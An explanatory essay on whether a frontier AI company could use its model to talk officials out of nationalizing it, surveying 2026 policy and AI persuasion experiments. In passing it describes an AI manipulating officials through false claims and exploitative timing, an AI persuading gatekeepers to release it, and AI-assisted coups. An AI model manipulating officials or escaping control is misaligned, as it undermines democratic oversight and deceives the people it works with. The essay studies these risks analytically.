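# Could an AI company persuade officials not to nationalize it?

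## What would it mean to persuade a state not to seize an AI company?

Nationalization means that a state takes ownership or full control of a private company, with or without the company's consent. Governments have nationalized railways, banks, mines and oil fields, usually because they thought the business was too important or too close to collapse to leave with its owners. Some people now want governments to do the same with frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Any company facing nationalization would argue against it, but an AI company could also use its own model, which may be better at persuading people than any lobbyist it could hire.

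Suppose a government learns that a company's newest model can break into well-defended computer networks, and the president's advisers begin to consider putting the company under state control. A few dozen people will have a real say in the decision, including cabinet secretaries, senior legislators, security officials and government lawyers. The company uses its AI in every conversation with them. The AI reads everything each of them has said in public and drafts a separate briefing paper for each one. Before a lobbyist meets a senator, it predicts the senator's objections and rehearses answers with the lobbyist. During calls, it suggests the lobbyist's next sentence. Some officials ask it questions directly. Nobody offers money or makes threats, and six weeks later the advisers drop the plan.

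Whether this could happen depends a good deal on what the state was proposing to do in the first place.

### From reporting duties to seizure

Seizure is the most extreme way for a state to control an AI company, and most of the other ways leave the owners in place. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* frames the issue as who holds the models, who may release them and who has the final say over their use. States can get much of this control while the company stays privately owned, through licences, priority access, equity stakes or a say over releases. This is usually called soft nationalization.

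The mildest measure is a duty to report. In 2023 President Biden used the 1950 Defense Production Act to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters with the government. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the current arrangements are voluntary. An executive order of June 2026 invites companies to give federal agencies up to 30 days with a frontier model before release. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) described this as a large change of direction, but *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (Tech Times, 2026) pointed out that the government gained no authority to approve or block a launch. On 29 September the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They have since committed to hire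 outside auditors by the end of the year and to have an independent oversight committee meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president, at the signing, praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

Release controls go further, because they let the state decide whether a model may be released at all. Congress has not given the government this power over AI models in general, although officials brought about a temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in 2026. Several bills would grant this power. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring (18 November 2026), describes the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican,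 introduced in June. The bill has 11 cosponsors from both parties and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or even internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Representative Ted Lieu, a Democrat, plans to push for a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

Talk of part-ownership became serious in June 2026. Fortune (2026) reported on 5 June that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had for some time been privately pitching a government stake to administration officials. In April he had also set out a formal proposal for a public wealth fund. On 5 June Trump told reporters that a stake could become almost "a partnership with the American public". Axios' *Trump* (2026) described technology executives as surprised, though Altman probably was not. Commerce Secretary Howard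 Lutnick wanted the shares to go into a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them to go into Trump Accounts, a federal savings scheme for children (Fortune, 2026, 18 June). *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (Ma, 2026) reported that David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, disliked the whole idea and warned against nationalization.

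The Trump administration has often taken stakes in companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counted 43 federal deals involving stock or warrants since the start of Trump's second term, at a cost of around $30 billion. Many use structures whose legal authority is untested. The best known is the purchase of 9.9% of the chip maker Intel in August 2025, which came without a board seat. The government also considered taking over Spirit Airlines outright, as Fortune (2026) noted on 6 June. Trump was still noncommittal about AI developers in the autumn, answering "I might" when TIME asked about stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. By then OpenAI had discussed handing over 5%, and a person familiar with Anthropic had told Reuters that the company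 had held no such talks.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much: his American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on 18 June, would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of 50% in their own stock. Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes how the fund would work. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. They would use the fund's voting shares to block decisions they thought harmful to the public. Companies with both AI and other businesses would have to split them. Half the votes is a little short of full control on paper, but no other shareholder could do much against it, so the plan is on the border of nationalization. The bill had no cosponsors that June, and when Columbia Gorge News checked, it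 had not yet received a number or been assigned to a committee.

A Republican draft bill mentions nationalization explicitly. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presented the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act as a discussion draft on 18 March. Section 603 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The last of the programme's eight tasks is to propose options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) criticizes the bill for directing the department to study nationalization. That is a fair reading, because officials would write down the options and someone else would have to choose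 one.

Section 602 of the draft has had less attention but would matter sooner. It would require developers of advanced systems to give the Secretary of Energy their code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. A developer that refused could not deploy the system and would pay at least $1 million a day. A government that had a copy of the weights would already have much of what it would gain by seizing the company.

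Prohibition is another threat to an AI company. The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence on 3 September, and its sponsors introduced it in both houses that month, as H.R. 10538 in the House. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, says the bill would bar anyone from building or deploying superintelligence and would halt advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and reviews in place. People who broke the ban would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies the "corporate death penalty". *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that developers of advanced AI would need permits, and that the new agency's head would have complete access to their data centres and systems and could decide what counts as advanced. The state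 would own nothing under this bill, but it would decide whether a frontier AI company could stay in business. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would prevent medical and economic gains. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in the first days of January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

They would start again in a friendlier Congress. Crowell & Moring reports that Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and that 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Trump keeps his veto and has said he would never stifle AI's growth.

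Outright seizure therefore looks some way off in the United States. It has advocates, such as Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, and committed opponents, such as Adam Thierer in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, maintains that the nationalization of AI "has already begun", but he counts subsidies, procurement and export controls as nationalization. The Cairo Review's article calls the same developments soft nationalization and treats seizure as an option for a crisis. That seems the better usage, because an official might welcome small government stakes and voluntary testing but find a takeover absurd. The article names four things that could bring Washington closer to seizure: a model that crosses a widely recognized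 danger threshold, a leap in capability that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough.

Chinese leaders have much more power over their companies and, partly for that reason, less need to own them. The Cairo Review's article describes their approach as "state steering". Officials can already shape what an AI company does through cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, procurement, the allocation of computing power and informal guidance from the party. A takeover would give them little more control and could do harm, since the leading Chinese developers depend on young engineers, commercial customers and open research networks, any of which a state-run laboratory might lose. A 2025 law also reaffirmed the place of private firms in the Chinese economy. A Chinese company that wanted to keep its independence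 would therefore usually have to persuade officials on a long series of small decisions rather than a single large one.

American companies, too, can avoid seizure by arguing for a milder kind of control. Kalash suggests that a state stake of 1, 2 or 5% could serve an AI company as "political insurance", cheaper than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that the government should have authority to block training runs and releases, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. His stated reason was that only law can bind every company. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that only giants can afford. If a government talks of a takeover and settles for audits, it is hard to tell whether a company persuaded it, because it may have wanted the audits all along.

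### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or decides through communication, without payment or threats. A company could also use other means to prevent a takeover, and would probably combine several. It would be bribery to promise a well-paid job next year to the official drafting the takeover order, and a threat to tell the Pentagon that the company will switch off, on the day the president signs, the model that military analysts use. Dependence can deter a takeover without any communication, because a department that runs its daily work on the company's AI may fear the disruption. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement, as when the AI tells each of ten undecided officials that the other nine have already come out against the plan.

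Persuasion can be hard to distinguish from threats and bargains. "Our best engineers will leave if you nationalize us" is an argument if the engineers would leave of their own accord, and a threat if the executives intend to organize the walkout. The stake that Altman discussed is also hard to classify. It is a bargain rather than a bribe, because the state would receive something of value but no official would personally profit. Only his case for accepting the bargain is persuasion. Kalash worries that the bargain may make the government slower to investigate a company it partly owns.

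Honest persuasion of officials is ordinary lobbying, which the First Amendment protects as part of the right to petition the government. Officials often want to hear from AI companies, since few other people can explain how a proposed rule would affect a training run or a data centre. Lobbying is tolerable because the official can still judge for herself. She knows who is talking and what they want, and she can check their claims or call a competitor or a critic. Manipulation takes away her ability to judge. If she relies on a forged risk assessment, her decision follows the forger's wishes whatever the facts are, and the voters who gave her power lose some of that power without knowing it. Some manipulation is already illegal in the United States, where it is a crime to knowingly give a federal agency a materially false statement.

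AI will make the boundary between persuasion and manipulation harder to see. Lobbyists have always tailored their arguments to their audience, such as by talking to farm-state senators about farms. An AI that writes forty accurate briefings, each built around what its reader already cares about, does the same thing more thoroughly. This becomes manipulation if the briefings contradict one another, or if the AI schedules calls with an official for eleven at night because he gives way when he is tired.

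### Three strengths of superhuman persuasion

Superhuman persuasion means persuading better than the best human advocates on the same task. People use the phrase for abilities that have little in common, so we can't usefully argue about it without specifying how much better.

The weakest case is an AI slightly better than the best lobbyist in Washington, one that wins over a few more listeners in every hundred. Whether that matters depends on how close the decision is. Suppose a takeover needs a simple majority and the Senate stands 53 to 47 in favour. Four senators who change sides would defeat it, and an AI with a small edge might persuade them. If the Senate stands 75 to 25, the company needs 26, and a small edge would help very little. The AI would also be cheap and could lobby everyone at once, which no single lobbyist can, so some of its advantage would come from volume rather than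 skill.

A much stronger AI could change most people's minds on contested questions. Even with good arguments on both sides, an official who leaned towards seizure would, more often than not, lean against it after talking to the AI. A company with such an AI would win most disputes in which officials listened to it. It could still lose if officials declined to meet, or if the case for seizure was hard to dispute, for example because its model had just shut down a power grid.

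The strongest form of persuasion would be an AI that could make anyone believe anything. A government could defend itself only by never listening to it, and a company that had it could aim for much more than staying private. Such a system would arguably meet the definition of superintelligence in Sanders and Casar's summary, which includes AI able to disempower humanity by undermining the American government.

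Arguments about AI persuasion go wrong when people treat evidence about one of these versions as evidence about another. An experiment in which a chatbot beats professional campaigners supports the weak version but is hardly any evidence for the strongest. Likewise, showing that mind control is a fantasy doesn't show that a modest edge is harmless in a close vote.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The book lists six "superpowers" that an advanced AI might have, including social manipulation. An AI could use this power, for example, to talk human gatekeepers into releasing it from confinement, or to persuade states and organizations to adopt some course of action. Bostrom had in mind an AI that does the persuading itself, in pursuit of its own goals.

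In October 2023 Altman wrote on X that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to some very strange outcomes. If he is right, a company could have a superhumanly persuasive AI while governments still held all their ordinary powers over the company and were still deciding whether to use them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would draw the leading AI work into a state project within a few years.

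Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group, possibly the leaders of an AI company, could use advanced AI to seize power. They counted persuasion among the capabilities that would help, along with cyber attack, strategic planning and AI systems with secret loyalties. The company in the case of the few dozen officials is only trying to keep what it has, and much of what it does is legal. Executives would therefore have fewer scruples about trying this than about a coup, and outsiders would find it harder to say when it became wrong.

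### The argument in five claims

The idea that a company could talk a state out of seizing it comes to five claims:

1. AI out-persuades the best human advocates, by enough to change decisions.
2. This holds for officials, who have staff, expertise and often settled views, as well as for the members of the public who take part in experiments.
3. It survives a known motive and rival advocates. The officials know that the company wants to stay private, and the company's opponents may have capable AI too.
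4. It reaches enough decision-makers on every route, a route being one legal way for a state to take control, such as a statute or an emergency order.
5. It lasts as long as the threat does, through elections, changes of staff and fresh incidents.

The argument needs all five claims to be true, which can be unlikely even if each claim is likely. If each had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all of them held would be about 33%. They are not really independent, since an AI of the strongest kind would make all five true. An AI with a slight edge could satisfy the first claim and fail on the fourth, because one unpersuaded president with an emergency power might be able to undo the effect of persuading everyone else.

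The company also doesn't need to persuade anyone if the state never tries to take it over, and in late 2026 the American government shows little wish to. The claims would be tested in a crisis, when officials would be frightened, short of time and perhaps reliant on the company to explain what its model could do. It is unclear whom that would help, because officials would have less time to check what the company says but might also be frightened enough to stop talking to it.

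## How persuasive is AI in experiments?

Of the five claims, researchers have most directly tested the first, that AI is more persuasive than the best human advocates. In typed conversations with members of the public, the AI models of early 2026 beat champion debaters and professional canvassers by around five points on a 100-point scale. They seem to have won mostly by writing more, and faster, than a person can. Little of the effect remained ten months later.

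### How a persuasion experiment works

In a typical experiment, people rate how much they agree with a statement, such as a proposal to raise a tax, on a scale from 0 to 100. Researchers then randomly assign each person to talk to an AI that argues for the statement, a human who argues for it, or an AI that discusses a nonpolitical subject. Afterwards, everyone rates the statement again.

The people who chat about a neutral subject form the control group. Many people answer slightly differently when asked a question a second time, and a pleasant chat on any subject might make them more agreeable. Both effects can occur in the control group, but it doesn't hear the argument, so researchers can subtract its change from the change in the other groups. If people who talked to the persuading AI go from 40 to 55 on average, and the control group goes from 40 to 42, the AI's effect is 13 percentage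 points (pp). If the groups are large, random assignment makes them alike in other respects, so the argument is the only likely cause of the difference.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used a more elaborate version of this subtraction. They averaged answers to three questions to get each rating, then fitted a statistical model to predict a person's final rating from the first rating, the issue, the type of persuader and how many of these conversations the person had already had. The model also allows for some persuaders being better than others and some participants being easier to persuade. The AI's effect is the gap in final ratings between people who heard its arguments and people in the control group who started with the same rating.

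A shift of 13 pp is the average change in people's ratings, not the share of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 13 points, or one person in five might have moved by 65 while the rest didn't move at all. An official whose support for a takeover falls from 80 to 67 still favours it, but one whose support falls from 55 to 42 might vote the other way. A company trying to stop a takeover would therefore care about how many officials are near the middle as well as about the average shift.

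### AI against debaters and canvassers

AI has only recently become more persuasive than people in experiments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) summarizes a meta-analysis of seven studies from 2023 to 2025, which found that AI and humans were about equally persuasive on average. The results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

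Hackenburg and colleagues ran their four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with support from the UK government's AI Security Institute. In total, 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The researchers preregistered each experiment, publishing their analysis plan before they collected data, so they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards. The first three experiments concerned ten positions on British policy. A typical conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes, and participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The AI persuaders were versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, which the researchers told to persuade by supplying information.

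AI beat ordinary participants, the weakest human opponents, by 8.2 pp. The researchers also recruited the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, and then 56 elite debaters, some of whom had competed at world championships. AI beat the debaters by 4.6 pp, even though they chose their issues, researched them in advance, held about five practice conversations each with real participants, and could win bonuses of £1,000.

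Debaters are used to impressing judges, and people who persuade strangers for a living might do better, so for the third experiment the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The canvassers had held a median of roughly 10,000 persuasive conversations with strangers in their careers. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour, plus prizes. They moved people by 6.9 pp compared with the control group. AI moved people by 5.9 pp more than the canvassers did, making its effect nearly twice as large.

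No individual in any of these groups did better than AI's average of 13.9 pp. Human persuaders within a group also differed surprisingly little, typically by about 0.7 pp once the researchers had allowed for chance. If that holds more widely, a company would gain little by looking for a slightly more gifted lobbyist, at least for typed conversations with strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that they did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and that any of these might do better.

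In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters had a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own record and see what the AI would have written at important moments. Coaching helped, but they still lost to the AI. In the same experiment, the researchers also limited one AI to writing roughly as much and as fast as a human debater.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Shortfall against unrestricted AI (pp) |
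|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | none |

The debaters trail the AI by 6.0 pp here rather than 4.6 because the table compares them only with the AI conversations in their own experiment, while the smaller figure uses AI's average across experiments. In the table, coaching removed about a third of the gap. Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages had a much larger effect, leaving it tied with the coached debaters.

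Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers gave each model a new target length every day. If the debaters' average message has E words, the model's average so far is M, and the researchers have collected a share p of the conversations they want, the next day's target is (E − pM) / (1 − p). For example, if E is 51 and a model has averaged 61 words halfway through the experiment, its next target is 41, which would bring its final average down to 51. This method matches only the average length, so single messages could be a good deal longer or shorter.

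Going by the coaching result, a company could get some of the AI's persuasive advantage by having its lobbyists rehearse with it. To get all of that advantage in a setting like this one, the company would need officials to type questions to the AI themselves.

### Why the AI won

Hackenburg and colleagues think that AI won because it made more factual claims. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across the 13 human and AI groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

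Participants' ratings fit this account. They rated the slowed AI's arguments about 12 points weaker than the unrestricted AI's, and felt they had learned less by about the same amount. Their sense that the AI understood them fell by only about 7 points, and they found the slowed AI more human. In 71% of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening. These persuaders did no better than those who relied on facts.

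This is good evidence that volume matters but weaker evidence about why. The researchers assigned length and speed, not the number of claims, so some other feature of long, quick messages could be responsible. A longer list of claims might contain the one argument that suits a particular reader, or readers might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing each item. An official with a knowledgeable staff should be more vulnerable in the first case, because the AI could find a consideration they had all missed. In the second case, a staff member who summarizes twelve pages in one would remove much of the effect.

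Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, so a company could probably get much of the benefit without lying. Some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders, but others were much less accurate, and a company could not count on its audience to notice false claims. People who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up. But an official who later found a false claim might stop listening.

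Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar weakness on questions that have a right answer. Participants answered puzzles about physics, probability and logic, discussed some of them with an adviser for up to five minutes, and then answered again. In one experiment they followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, though the human advisers were fellow participants, not experts. In other experiments the AI always argued for the wrong answer. People who learned the correct answer after each conversation soon became wary and followed the AI only 21% of the time, compared with 48% for people who got no such feedback. Officials deciding whether to nationalize a company would be in much the same position as the people without feedback, because they would have no quick way to learn whether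 the company's predictions were right.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, reports that in an earlier and larger British experiment, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than single written messages, depending on the model. Tailoring the arguments to a person's attitudes and background added little. That tailoring was probably crude compared with what an AI could do with a senator's entire public record, so personalization may still prove useful with officials. But so far the evidence favours well-informed conversations over tailored briefing papers.

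### Getting people to give money

A company needs officials to do something, such as vote against a bill or advise the president to wait. Changing what people say they believe doesn't always change what they do. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on people's attitudes were unrelated to its effects on their actions, and conversations packed with information were less effective at producing political action.

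Their fourth experiment therefore measured donations. Participants talked to an AI, a professional canvasser or, in the control group, an AI that discussed something neutral. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments. The researchers told it to explain what a donation achieves in practice, a strategy that had worked for political action.

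People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large. The AI raised the share of people who gave anything by 6 percentage points more than the canvassers did, and its donors gave 13 pence more on average.

This is better evidence than a change on a rating scale, because people gave up real money. But they had received the money a few minutes earlier, it was no more than a pound, and few people are against helping children. An official who drops a takeover plan may anger her party or her president, and would have to answer for it if the company's model later caused a disaster. The canvassers could also only type, whereas they presumably do most of their work in person, where they can smile at people and see how they react.

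### What remained after ten months

In September 2026 the researchers invited all the participants back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same issues again, most about ten months after the conversation and some after five.

Right after the conversation, AI had moved these people by 12.9 pp. At the follow-up, the effect was 1.9 pp (95% confidence interval: 0.4 to 3.3), about a seventh of its initial size. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. AI's effect was still larger than the humans', but by only 1.5 pp.

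About four and a half months after the donations experiment, the researchers gave its participants another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on what people gave the second time.

The follow-up deserves as much attention as the original results, although the researchers had not preregistered it and many of the original participants did not return. They checked whether selective drop-out could explain AI's remaining lead over the humans and concluded that it could not. The small effect that remained after ten months is also evidence against the common objection that participants in persuasion experiments merely tell researchers what they want to hear, since politeness would be unlikely to last that long.

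A comparison with other experiments suggests that most of the effect of a conversation with AI disappears within weeks, but that a small part can last much longer. According to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author of two studies published in December 2025, told the news agency AFP that around half of the effect remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. If an effect of 12.9 pp halved every month, only about 0.01 pp would remain after ten months, not the 1.9 pp that did. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different people and issues.

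The timing of the decision would therefore matter. If the president has to decide on an emergency order by Friday, most of the AI's effect on an adviser it persuaded on Wednesday will remain. If a bill spends a year in committee, she has time to drift back toward her earlier view. The company could have the AI talk to her again every month, and perhaps the effects would last or add up, but Hackenburg and colleagues list this as an unanswered question. The company could also seek a public commitment while the effect was fresh. A senator who announces on television that she opposes a takeover may keep to that position to stay consistent, even after her private doubts return. None of the participants had to take a public position, so the experiments cannot show how often this would happen.

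### Voters and campaign advertisements

People have firmer views on presidential candidates than on most policies, so elections are a harder test. Lin and colleagues, including Rand, ran experiments around three national elections and published them in Nature in 2025. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the US experiment, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin and colleagues told the AI to be respectful, keep to facts and fit its case to what each person had said about their political preferences. On average, people moved 2 to 3 points towards the candidate it argued for, and about a third of that shift remained a month later.

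The size of the effect varied widely. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that two months before the election, the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points towards Trump. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, the AI moved supporters of the other side by about 10 points. The effect was also above 10 points in a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs.

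This is probably because Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and made up their minds, while few people in Massachusetts had thought much about psychedelics. Most members of the public have probably thought even less about nationalizing AI companies, so an AI could probably shift their opinions a good deal. Officials who have worked on the subject for months may be harder to persuade, as voters were about Trump.

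Rand also asked how people would vote if the election were held that day. According to Vanguard, about one in 25 Americans switched, as did roughly one in 10 Canadians and Poles, though Rand added that intentions are not votes. A switch of one in 25 could have decided several recent American elections, but at that rate only about one official in a group of thirty would change their mind.

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants in these experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them. An official talking to a company's AI would know this too. The official would also know what the company wanted, which may be a bigger obstacle to persuasion.

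Lin and colleagues compared the AI with political advertising, not with human persuaders. Its effect on Trump voters was roughly four times that of advertisements other researchers had tested in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. But advertising is a weak benchmark, since it realistically shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point, according to Vargiu and Nai.

A 2026 benchmark compared newer models with standard campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The seven models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, outperformed the advertisements. The second experiment covered immigration and the minimum wage, and each AI argued against the view the participant already held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an effect of 18.7 pp, GPT-5 of 15.6, Gemini 3 of 14.7 and Grok 4 of 11.8. The researchers used a yes-or-no measure of people's positions rather than the 0 to 100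 scale, so these figures come closer to counting people who changed sides and are not comparable with the 13.9 pp from the British experiments.

The models ranked in much the same order in both experiments. The overall averages are imprecise, so the gap between Claude and Grok could be partly chance, but on the minimum wage alone, where the estimates are tighter, Claude led Grok by 16.7 to 10.7. So it would matter somewhat which company was trying to avoid nationalization. A company's own model could also decline to argue its case. In one conversation, Claude declined to take a side and presented both.

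All the models were more persuasive when they argued for a policy than when they argued against one. Claude's effect was 26.2 pp when it argued in favour and 11.8 pp when it argued against. It is unclear whether a company arguing against nationalization would face the same disadvantage, because on both issues the case in favour was also the Democratic position, and different people heard each case. The models may argue better for the left, or the conservatives who heard the case in favour may have been easier to persuade.

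The benchmark also gives mixed evidence on whether facts make AI persuasive. When the researchers told the models to concentrate on information, Claude and Grok became more persuasive, but GPT-5's effect fell from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. They then had another AI rate the strategies used in 4,790 conversations, and found that citing sources and numbers had almost no association with persuasion. Asking people to do something, such as sign a petition or phone their representative, had the strongest association. Lin and colleagues, however, found that an AI became far less persuasive when they stopped it from using facts.

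These findings may conflict less than they seem to. An AI forbidden to mention facts is likely to be worse at conversation overall, so some of its loss of persuasiveness could have other causes. A model can also make many claims without being told to, or make them clumsily when told to. The benchmark didn't assign strategies at random either, and an AI may be more inclined to suggest signing a petition to someone who is already starting to agree. It seems fairly safe to conclude that an AI needs facts to persuade, but it is much less certain that thirty facts persuade better than ten.

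### Who the experiments leave out

Nearly all these participants signed up online and were paid to have a conversation. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because the participants have promised their attention and probably don't hold their opinions very strongly. Simon likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than changing their mind once you have it.

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of 2026 and found few. One campaign had a chatbot send text messages to voters, and only 1.7% of the voters replied. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost badly. If the advertisements had won over many voters late in the campaign, one would expect polls to have underestimated the Republicans, but they underestimated the Democrats by about four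 points in important races.

The reply rate is a problem for anyone who hopes to sway the public with chatbots. The election result is weak evidence, because an AI-generated advertisement is still an advertisement, and a party can lose for many reasons. Neither is very relevant to whether a company could persuade a few dozen officials. A frontier AI company doesn't need unsolicited texts to reach cabinet secretaries, who will generally take its calls. But they may not be willing to spend fourteen minutes typing to a chatbot.

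If officials prefer to meet in person or talk by phone, the company could lose much of the advantage that AI showed in these experiments. A debater's average message of 54 words takes about twenty seconds to say aloud, but it took more than a minute and a half to arrive. The researchers had also disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-generated text, which stopped debaters from using prepared answers. A good lobbyist can make far more claims in a meeting than a good debater can at a keyboard, and an official can't skim ahead when an AI is speaking. Researchers have begun to study spoken persuasion by AI. *The AI's Poker Face* describes a randomized experiment in which 616 people held spoken conversations with GPT-4o on a contested topic. The experiment compared an AI that pushed a position with one that did not, so it doesn't show whether an AI would be more persuasive than a lobbyist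 in conversation.

The persuaders and the participants were also strangers to each other. A senator may have known a company's chief lobbyist for fifteen years and have good reason to trust him. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that AI's lead over strangers may not hold against persuaders the audience already knows. The participants also had little at stake, because they could change their minds about a British policy without anyone noticing.

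None of these experiments was designed to test officials. The nearest thing to evidence about experts comes from the British experiments, where AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 pp among participants who knew the issue and 7.0 pp among those who did not. This suggests that AI can beat human advocates even when the audience is informed, but it is also some reason to expect a smaller lead among people who know more.

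The gap of 1.6 pp between two groups of online volunteers gives us almost no idea how far AI could move an expert official. The figures measure AI's lead over human persuaders, so they don't show how far the better-informed participants moved in total. Those participants may have resisted all persuaders more, or human persuaders may have done relatively well with them. A member of the public who knows a lot about a policy is also very different from a security official who has spent three years on AI and has seen test results that the company never published.

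## Does AI persuasion level off as models improve?

A lead of around five points over champion debaters is superhuman persuasion, but only barely. An AI would have to be far more persuasive to change most officials' minds, so a company's chance of success depends partly on how quickly persuasiveness grows as models improve. Two large studies suggest that making models bigger yields smaller and smaller gains in persuasiveness. But some of the other ways developers improve models have made a larger difference.

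### Bigger models

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 25,982 people. The researchers had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American policy issues. Some people read a message of about 200 words by a model, some read one by a human researcher, and the control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their agreement with the policy. The preprint, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), gives the details.

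A message from a model of average size moved people by 5.8 percentage points. Size here means the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a trained model. Each doubling of size added about 0.9 percentage points, so going from 10 billion parameters to 20 billion helped as much as going from 100 billion to 200 billion, which costs far more.

A logarithmic curve keeps rising, but more and more slowly. The evidence for a ceiling comes from the researchers' attempt to explain the curve. They scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. This score predicted persuasiveness, while length, reading level, and moral or emotional language did not. After the researchers adjusted for the score, larger models were no longer clearly more persuasive. The most advanced models already had perfect scores, so they could not improve on this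 measure.

Comparisons between individual models also suggest a ceiling. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, the most advanced models in the study, were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. The researchers assumed that the two advanced models had 300 billion parameters each, and at that size the curve predicts a lead of nearly 5 points over Qwen1.5-7B.

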